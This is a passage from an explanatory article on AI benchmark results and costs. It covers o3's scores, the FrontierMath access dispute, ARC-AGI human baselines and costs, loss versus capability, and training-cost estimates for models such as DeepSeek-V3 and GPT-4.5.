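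| Codeforces rating | 808 (11th percentile) | 1673 (89th) | 2727 | 2706 | Ratings are relative to human competitors |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% | No baseline |
| FrontierMath | under 2% | under 2% (o1-preview) | 25.2% | about 10% | 19% (average team, on a sample) |

The scores for GPT-4o and o1 on AIME and GPQA Diamond are for one attempt, but the December scores for o3 may not be. OpenAI's presentation compared o3's 96.7% on AIME with 83.3% for o1, which matches the score o1 reached in September with 64 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, *o3 oh my*, a commentary on the announcement, compares o3's 87.7% with 78% for o1, which is also close to o1's score with 64 attempts. For AIME, the 91.6% scored by the released version of o3 is probably a fairer comparison with o1's 74%.

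**AIME** answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost always wrong. The people in the table had already qualified through an earlier contest. OpenAI reported that the released o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 exam with one attempt and access to tools, and 100% when the most common answer from eight attempts was used. By then, AIME could no longer be used to distinguish the best models.

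GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen because experts could answer them and skilled people from other fields mostly could not, even with web access. The experts OpenAI recruited as a baseline scored 69.7%. OpenAI cautioned that o1's higher score did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. Models passed 90% in late 2025, leaving little room for higher scores.

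Codeforces runs programming contests and rates competitors by their results against one another. In its o1 tests, OpenAI simulated these contests and allowed up to ten submissions per problem. 42neurons lists the released o3's rating as 2706, and Buntz (2025) reports that the model outperforms 99% of human competitors. Ratings have no upper limit, but very few human competitors still rank above the leading models.

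SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4-mini reasoning AI model* reports 69.1% for the released o3, but OpenAI ran only the 477 tasks that worked on its own systems. On the full set, o3's score could be anywhere from 66% to 70.5%, depending on its results on the other 23. Scores passed 80% in late 2025, and small differences between the top models now mean little.

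**FrontierMath** contains original problems that can take specialists hours or days. The most surprising result in the o3 announcement was on this benchmark, as was the most serious dispute over a result. It too is no longer difficult for the leading models of late 2026.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, to keep them out of training data, and software could check the answers. No model that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of them. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, using a large amount of test-time compute.

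Many readers took this as a sign that AI could do research mathematics. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that the benchmark's problems varied widely in difficulty. About a quarter were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad or an advanced undergraduate course, and only about a quarter were at research level. A score of 25% could therefore come largely from the easier problems.

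On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support in creating the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about that support. After criticism on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then an associate director of Epoch AI, admitted that the organization should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched.

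OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent checks. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

The arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage even if it kept its promise, because it could see the problems and its competitors could not. A company with that access can choose training data or settings that suit the problems without training on them directly. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, but outsiders had to take the December score on trust.

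Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Four explanations are possible, and more than one may apply:

- **More compute.** OpenAI may have let the model think longer or make more attempts. Its December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's, as TechCrunch noted at the time.
- **Better supporting software.** OpenAI may have used a more capable internal program to run the model and select its answers.
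- **Different problems.** OpenAI probably used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 problems from a version dated February 2025.
- **A different model.** OpenAI said it had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on ARC-AGI, confirmed that the released model was different.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290, so the gap is about four times the combined standard error of 3.7 points. The lower score in OpenAI's own chart makes compute the best-supported explanation. If so, both results were accurate for their conditions, but customers could expect only the lower one.

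Epoch AI later measured a human baseline by giving eight teams, about 40 mathematics experts and strong students in total, 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. o4-mini, released alongside o3, solved about 22%. The problems were a selected sample and the time was short, so these figures do not apply directly to the full benchmark.

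### Evidence that o3's gain came after pretraining

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's loss figures with the models' overall capability. The comparison appears in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, give the figures:

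| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about one month's progress at OpenAI's average rate for the period, while the capability score rose by 22 points. The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. o3's slightly lower loss is consistent with a lightly updated version of that base model, but does not prove a common origin.

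GPT-4.5 can be used to estimate roughly how much pretraining contributed. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Even if the lower loss accounted for all 10 points, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point at that rate. On that estimate, post-training and longer reasoning accounted for more than 21 of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

Epoch AI's own index also shows a large gain. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, with an uncertainty range of 127 to 133, and o3 scored 147, with a range of 144 to 153, so the two ranges do not overlap.

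Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, which is not comparable with OpenAI's. Their capability scores still rose, from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The larger rise came with 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

The loss figures have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. This difference should not affect comparisons between GPT-4o and its successors if they split text the same way. A test on code could also miss improvements in other kinds of knowledge. Even so, any pretraining gains that the loss figures missed would have to be very large to account for much of a 22-point rise.

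Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The data cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation per answer, because the training taught o3 to use the longer chains of reasoning it writes. Pretraining still mattered, since o3 depended on a base model that had gained the necessary knowledge that way. Kaplan treats a model's loss as setting a rough minimum for its capability, but no maximum.

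## o3's ARC-AGI score and the human baseline

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it presented the model's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles, or 87.5% with far more compute, while GPT-4o had solved 5%. o3 did better than the average online worker, but not as well as ten such workers combined. The version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later scored much lower.

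### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He later co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the test. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems rather than how much it has learned in advance. Each puzzle shows one to ten pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

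o3 failed one puzzle whose rule seemed obvious to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*: draw a line between the single blue squares, and turn any rectangle the line crosses blue. The small example below follows the same rule, with B for blue, R for red and dots for empty cells.

```
Input             Output
. . . R R . .     . . . B B . .
B . . R R . B     B B B B B B B
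. . . . . . .     . . . . . . .
. R R . . . .     . R R . . . .
. R R . . . .     . R R . . . .
```

The two single blue cells are in the same row, so a blue line joins them. The line crosses the upper rectangle, and the whole rectangle turns blue. The lower rectangle stays red because the line misses it. From this example alone, a solver could also conclude that the highest rectangle always turns blue. Further examples rule out such alternatives.

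An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and ARC Prize allows two attempts. People see the puzzle as a picture, but the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December accepted only text, so it received each grid as rows of symbols.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles and 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles. It keeps a further set for competitions in which systems run offline.

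### From 0% to 87.5%

Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, close to 0% for GPT-4, and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet says that programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs, chose among their outputs by vote, and scored 42% on the public evaluation set. The puzzles were therefore very hard for a language model answering directly, but trial and error could already solve many of them.

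ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute chosen by OpenAI. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview to distinguish it from the released model.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Tokens in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

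A sample is one run of the model on a puzzle. ARC Prize's report does not explain how OpenAI chose its final answers from the samples. On the semi-private puzzles, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens at both levels of compute. The higher level, which ARC Prize puts at about 172 times the compute of the lower, therefore used more samples rather than longer ones.

The score rose by only 11.8 points with 171 times as many samples, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Because there were only 100 puzzles, the 95% margin of error on the score of 87.5% is about 6.5 points in either direction.

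### What people score

LeGris and colleagues gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five puzzles, chosen at random from the training or the evaluation set. After completing a tutorial puzzle, they had up to three attempts at each puzzle, with no time limit per puzzle, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle.

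| Puzzle set | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| 400 evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The last column gives results for up to three attempts. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. The two-attempt average for the evaluation set would be 52.4% if they had gone on to fail every remaining puzzle, and 65.4% if they had solved them all. About 34% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and 17% solved none.

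o3-preview attempted the same 400 evaluation puzzles, so this set allows the most direct comparison. Other human figures are easy to confuse with the 60.2% average:

| Figure | o3-preview's score | Does the comparison support "human level"? |
|---|---|---|
| 60.2%: average online worker, evaluation set, two attempts | 82.8% and 91.5% | Yes, for an average online worker. The puzzles are the same. |
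| 76.2%: average online worker, training set, three attempts | 75.7% and 87.5% | No. The training puzzles are easier, and o3-preview had practised on most of them. |
| 97.8%: evaluation puzzles solved by at least one worker in two attempts | 91.5% | No. o3-preview solved fewer, even with 1,024 samples. |
| About 98%: people with technical degrees | 75.7% and 87.5% | No. The model scored lower, and the human figure comes from very few people on different puzzles. |
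| 85%: threshold for ARC Prize's Grand Prize | 87.5% | No. The threshold is a target for competitors, not a human score. |

The first comparison is fairly robust, because even the optimistic human estimate of 65.4% is 17 points below o3-preview's lower score. The participants also had small advantages, since they learned whether their first attempt was wrong and had to solve only the first part of the few puzzles with several parts. But they earned only $10 for the session plus a possible $1 bonus, so they had little reason to try hard.

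The 97.8% figure combines the attempts of about ten people, so it is a demanding standard for one system. But it shows that nearly all the puzzles were solvable by ordinary people, including most of those the model failed.

### What o3-preview cost per puzzle

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the price of other models. It has since revised its estimates twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. The current estimate for the high-compute run on the semi-private puzzles is:

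5.7 billion tokens × $80 per million = $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle

The two earlier prices can be worked out from the public evaluation set. Willison recorded ARC Prize's original figure of $6,677 for the low-compute run, and ARC Prize now lists $66,772. Divided by 111 million tokens, these give about $60 and $600 per million. Applied to the semi-private puzzles, the three prices produce very different costs:

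| Price used | Per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The listed cost of $66,772 seems not to have been updated in the second revision. At $80 per million tokens, 111 million tokens cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the listed $167. The figures for the high-compute run on the public set may contain another error. The run used 171 times as many samples as the low-compute run but, by ARC Prize's count, only 86 times as many tokens. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* mixes two price lists. It gives about $200 per puzzle for low compute and $3,400 for high compute, but at 172 times the low-compute cost, high compute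 would be $34,400 per puzzle.

ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. By current estimates, o3-preview cost about 5 times as much per puzzle with low compute and 900 times as much with high compute. With high compute, it solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional solution. The o3-preview figures are customer prices, so they do not show what the runs cost OpenAI.

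The price had fallen by early 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could do this kind of puzzle for about $12, largely because it ran fewer attempts in parallel.

### Practice, sampling and failures on easy puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. That set is intended for training and does not include the semi-private puzzles. Still, the model had far more practice than people who had seen one tutorial puzzle. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

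Practice on a narrow type of puzzle can greatly raise a model's score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored under 3% on puzzles from that version. A network as small as the first model cannot hold much general knowledge, so its score must reflect training and methods suited to this test.

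o3-preview scored 7 points higher on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones with low compute. That could be a sign that public puzzles or their solutions had leaked into its training data. It could also be chance, because the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

Repeated sampling raised o3-preview's score, but it cannot explain most of the gain, contrary to the objection that OpenAI relied on brute force. With six samples per puzzle, o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public evaluation set, while the GPT-4o system scored 42% on the same set with about 8,000 programs per puzzle. A GPT-4o program was probably much shorter than o3-preview's 46,000 tokens per sample on these puzzles, so the two systems differed less in total computation than in number of samples. Even so, each o3-preview attempt must have been far more likely to be right.

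o3-preview's failures are harder to reconcile with human-level reasoning. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people. The average online worker failed more puzzles than that, but o3-preview made different kinds of mistakes. It used tens of millions of tokens on a puzzle that Willison could solve by looking at it. Its higher average score therefore does not mean that it could do everything the average person could.

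A correct grid does not prove that the model found the intended rule, either. In the example above, someone who believed that the highest rectangle always turns blue would get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles organized by concept, to check both the models' answers and whether the rules they infer match the concepts people use. Judging a match takes some discretion, so this method is slower and less exact than scoring grids.

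### Could a larger GPT-4 have done it?

Chollet had long argued that language models could not adapt to new problems, but he accepted o3-preview's result as a breakthrough. In his account, a model like GPT-4 stores millions of small "programs" learned from text and responds to a prompt by retrieving and applying the one that fits. This works for familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires the model to combine several programs into one it has never used. Chollet believes o3 can do this by writing a chain of reasoning, which acts as a new program in ordinary language.

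He concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The evidence at the time favoured this view, since scores had risen by only about 5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4o while pretraining had grown enormously. OpenAI's loss figures also support it, because they suggest that o3's gains over GPT-4o came after pretraining. But nobody has trained a vastly larger GPT-4 without reasoning, so his claim remains untested.

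Chollet also wrote that the improvement proved "architecture is everything". That claim is less convincing, because the change was in how OpenAI trained and used the model. OpenAI has not disclosed any change to the network's design, and one of its researchers attributed o3's progress to more reinforcement learning.

Chollet suggested, in what he called speculation, that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that judged them, and that this search explained the huge token counts. But 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each account for the 57 million tokens per puzzle without any further search, although each sample may well include false starts and backtracking. Chollet also thought such systems depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, but a month later DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples.

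### The o3 that OpenAI released

Compared with o3-preview, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had less compute for each question, could take in images, and had additional training for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although the public puzzles could have appeared in its general training data.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports results at two settings for the amount of reasoning:

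| Model and setting | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | $2.52 | 2.9% | 53% |
| o3, low | $1.22 | 1.9% | 41% |
| o4-mini, medium | $0.23 | 2.3% | 42% |
| o4-mini, low | $0.05 | 1.6% | 21% |

At the medium setting, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. It returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. The score was well above the ceiling of about 30% that ARC Prize had seen for most models that write a single chain of reasoning. But it was 23 points below o3-preview's low-compute score and below the online workers' 60.2%, although those workers had attempted different puzzles. The claim that o3 outperformed average people on ARC-AGI-1 therefore applies to the preview, not to these results for the released model.

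o3 often failed to return an answer at the high setting. It answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles and got 82% of those right. That figure is misleading, because the puzzles it finished first tended to be the easier ones. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't show how much o3-preview gained from training on ARC-AGI puzzles, because OpenAI changed the model, the compute and the training data at the same time.

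### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids as the first version, but the puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. Before its launch, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. In ARC Prize's own tests before the launch, however, people averaged about 60%, though each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

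AI systems initially scored far below humans. GPT-4.5, the product of OpenAI's largest pretraining run at the time, scored 0%, according to Data Phoenix. Reasoning models did only slightly better, with o3-preview scoring an estimated 4% at low compute.

ARC Prize also holds a yearly competition for systems that run offline with limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that it won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% threshold.

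*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system from that competition, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Because the programs can run, the system can check a proposed rule against the examples. Chollet had listed this as something o3's chains of reasoning could not do. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

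### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions each level takes compared with a human baseline.

To set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public about $130 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants had one attempt at each game. At least two people completed each game, so ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the test "100% solvable by humans".

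A typical person would not necessarily complete every game. The study lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players solved the whole game in only 145 (42%). All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played one of the hardest did.

ARC Prize originally compared each player with the second-best human on each level. It later switched to the median human, because one lucky early choice could set an unfairly strict standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that efficient play on one level can make up for poor play on another. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

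AI scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the model's input.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | under 1% | no figure |
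| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 81.2% | no figure |

The spring scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the late 2026 scores from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the 100% score.

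OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with settings that let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

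The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since every model gets the same support. The provider adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a few moves earlier. With the adapter, the best models have matched or passed the median human player. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Running the whole test on GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. A higher reasoning setting did not always cost more. With the standard harness, the medium setting scored 38.6% for $48,000, while the maximum setting scored 62.7% for $26,000. At the maximum setting, the model finished games in fewer actions, which saved more computation than the extra reasoning used.

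Offline systems are also close behind. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, though no one has claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for this version.

Chollet wrote in 2024 that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for leading models for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy, in which case the new version would not fit Chollet's criterion.

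## What training has cost since GPT-4, 2024 to 2026

The data behind the 2.4-fold trend end in 2023, and the costs of later models can be compared with it only roughly, because large American developers have published few costs and outsiders' estimates use different definitions. The most expensive runs seem to have stayed near or somewhat above the trend until mid-2025. Since then, there has been too little evidence to tell whether any run has reached $1 billion. Meanwhile, company spending on compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, and most of it pays for research, not for the final training runs of released models.

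### The largest runs of 2024 and 2025

The last column shows the amortized cost that the trend predicts for each release date, starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Model | Released | Estimate | What the estimate covers | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | $170 million | Final run at cloud prices | $130 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | about $50 million | Amortized hardware and energy | $130 million |
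| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | at least $140 million | Final run at $2 per chip-hour | $220 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | a few tens of millions | Company statement, no definition | $220 million |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | about $400 million | Final run at rental prices | $220 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $500 million | Hardware use and energy | $300 million |

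Llama 3.1 405B is the best documented of these models because Meta published its chip time, 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100s. The $170 million estimate comes from the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index and implies a price of about $5.50 an hour. The amortized figure comes from the formula in Cottier's study, with the assumptions that an H100 cost $30,000, that servers and networking added as much as in the BLOOM example, and that the chips had been available for 1.3 years. That gives about $1.50 an hour, or $50 million including electricity. The run's cost is above the trend by the AI Index estimate and well below it by the amortized figure, which is the fairer comparison.

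Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, that amount of compute takes about 70 million chip-hours:

10^26 FLOP / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds per hour) ≈ 7.0 × 10^7 hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, training Grok 3 with 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million. The true cost was probably higher, since 10^26 is a lower bound on the model's training compute.

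Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both appear to be above the trend, but Grok 4 is the stronger evidence of faster growth because GPT-4.5's estimate uses rental prices. GPT-4.5's amortized cost may have been $200 million to $300 million, close to the predicted $220 million. The highest estimated cost grew about threefold a year, from GPT-4's $40 million to Grok 4's $500 million.

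### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

No training cost has caused more argument than DeepSeek's. The company's technical report on V3, from December 2024, lists the time used on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
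| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can take in | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also excludes staff and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At the prices assumed for Llama, the cluster would cost about $125 million including servers and networking, 22 times the cost of the run.

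DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 attracted little notice until the company released R1 in January 2025. Commentators then compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Some critics doubted the number, and others objected to the comparison. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 was roughly what one would expect given falling costs.

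The chip-hours themselves are credible, as a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B shows:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

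Meta and DeepSeek both got about 340 trillion operations a second from each chip, roughly a third of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, so DeepSeek did not need implausibly fast hardware. At the same price per chip-hour, V3 cost about an eleventh as much as Llama because it used about an eleventh as many parameters for each token and trained on a similar amount of text.

The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with a whole company's budget. If developing V3 took 2.2 times as much compute in total as its final run, the ratio Cottier's team found typical, the project's compute would have cost about $12 million. That is still cheap, but it excludes staff costs and any research that DeepSeek had charged to earlier models.

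DeepSeek published a separate cost for R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Of that, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, $10,000 to preparing training examples and $82,000 to R1 itself. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, again without experiments or staff, though some readers took $294,000 as the full price of a leading reasoning model.

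### GPT-4.5, the test of larger pretraining

GPT-4.5 shows what a developer could achieve in early 2025 by spending more on pretraining alone. OpenAI called it its largest model and trained it across several data centres, but did not publish its size or training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, said that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute.

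The cost estimates are consistent with that. Epoch AI's central estimate for the final run is about $400 million, with a range of roughly $170 million to $890 million. The range is wide because Epoch had to guess both the number of chips and the length of the run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, $400 million buys 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that computing for a six-month run of OpenAI's next large model could cost around half a billion dollars.

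OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released a month earlier. GPT-4o's scores in this comparison differ slightly from those published with o1.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
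| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its largest advantage over o3-mini was on factual questions, where a large model benefits from having more parameters to store knowledge. But o3-mini scored more than twice as high in mathematics at a small fraction of the price. People preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% of everyday conversations and 63% of professional ones, a modest gain for such a large increase in compute.

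GPT-4.5's price made its gain harder to justify. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1, a cheaper model that it said matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service. Developers lost access on July 14, less than five months after the launch, although ChatGPT subscribers could use the model for longer.

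GPT-4.5 compares even worse with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in the same week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently cost around a tenth as much to train, and it scored 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, against 137 for GPT-4.5. The index favors Anthropic's models because, 机器之心 reports, Anthropic tested them in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones. That difference could explain the 3.5-point lead, but not the tenfold gap in training cost.

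GPT-4.5's loss was ahead of OpenAI's trend, so these results don't show that larger pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI had scaled the model up without training it in long reasoning, the method that was then producing the fastest gains. Epoch AI later argued that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by expanding its post-training.

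### Why the final run is a smaller part of the bill

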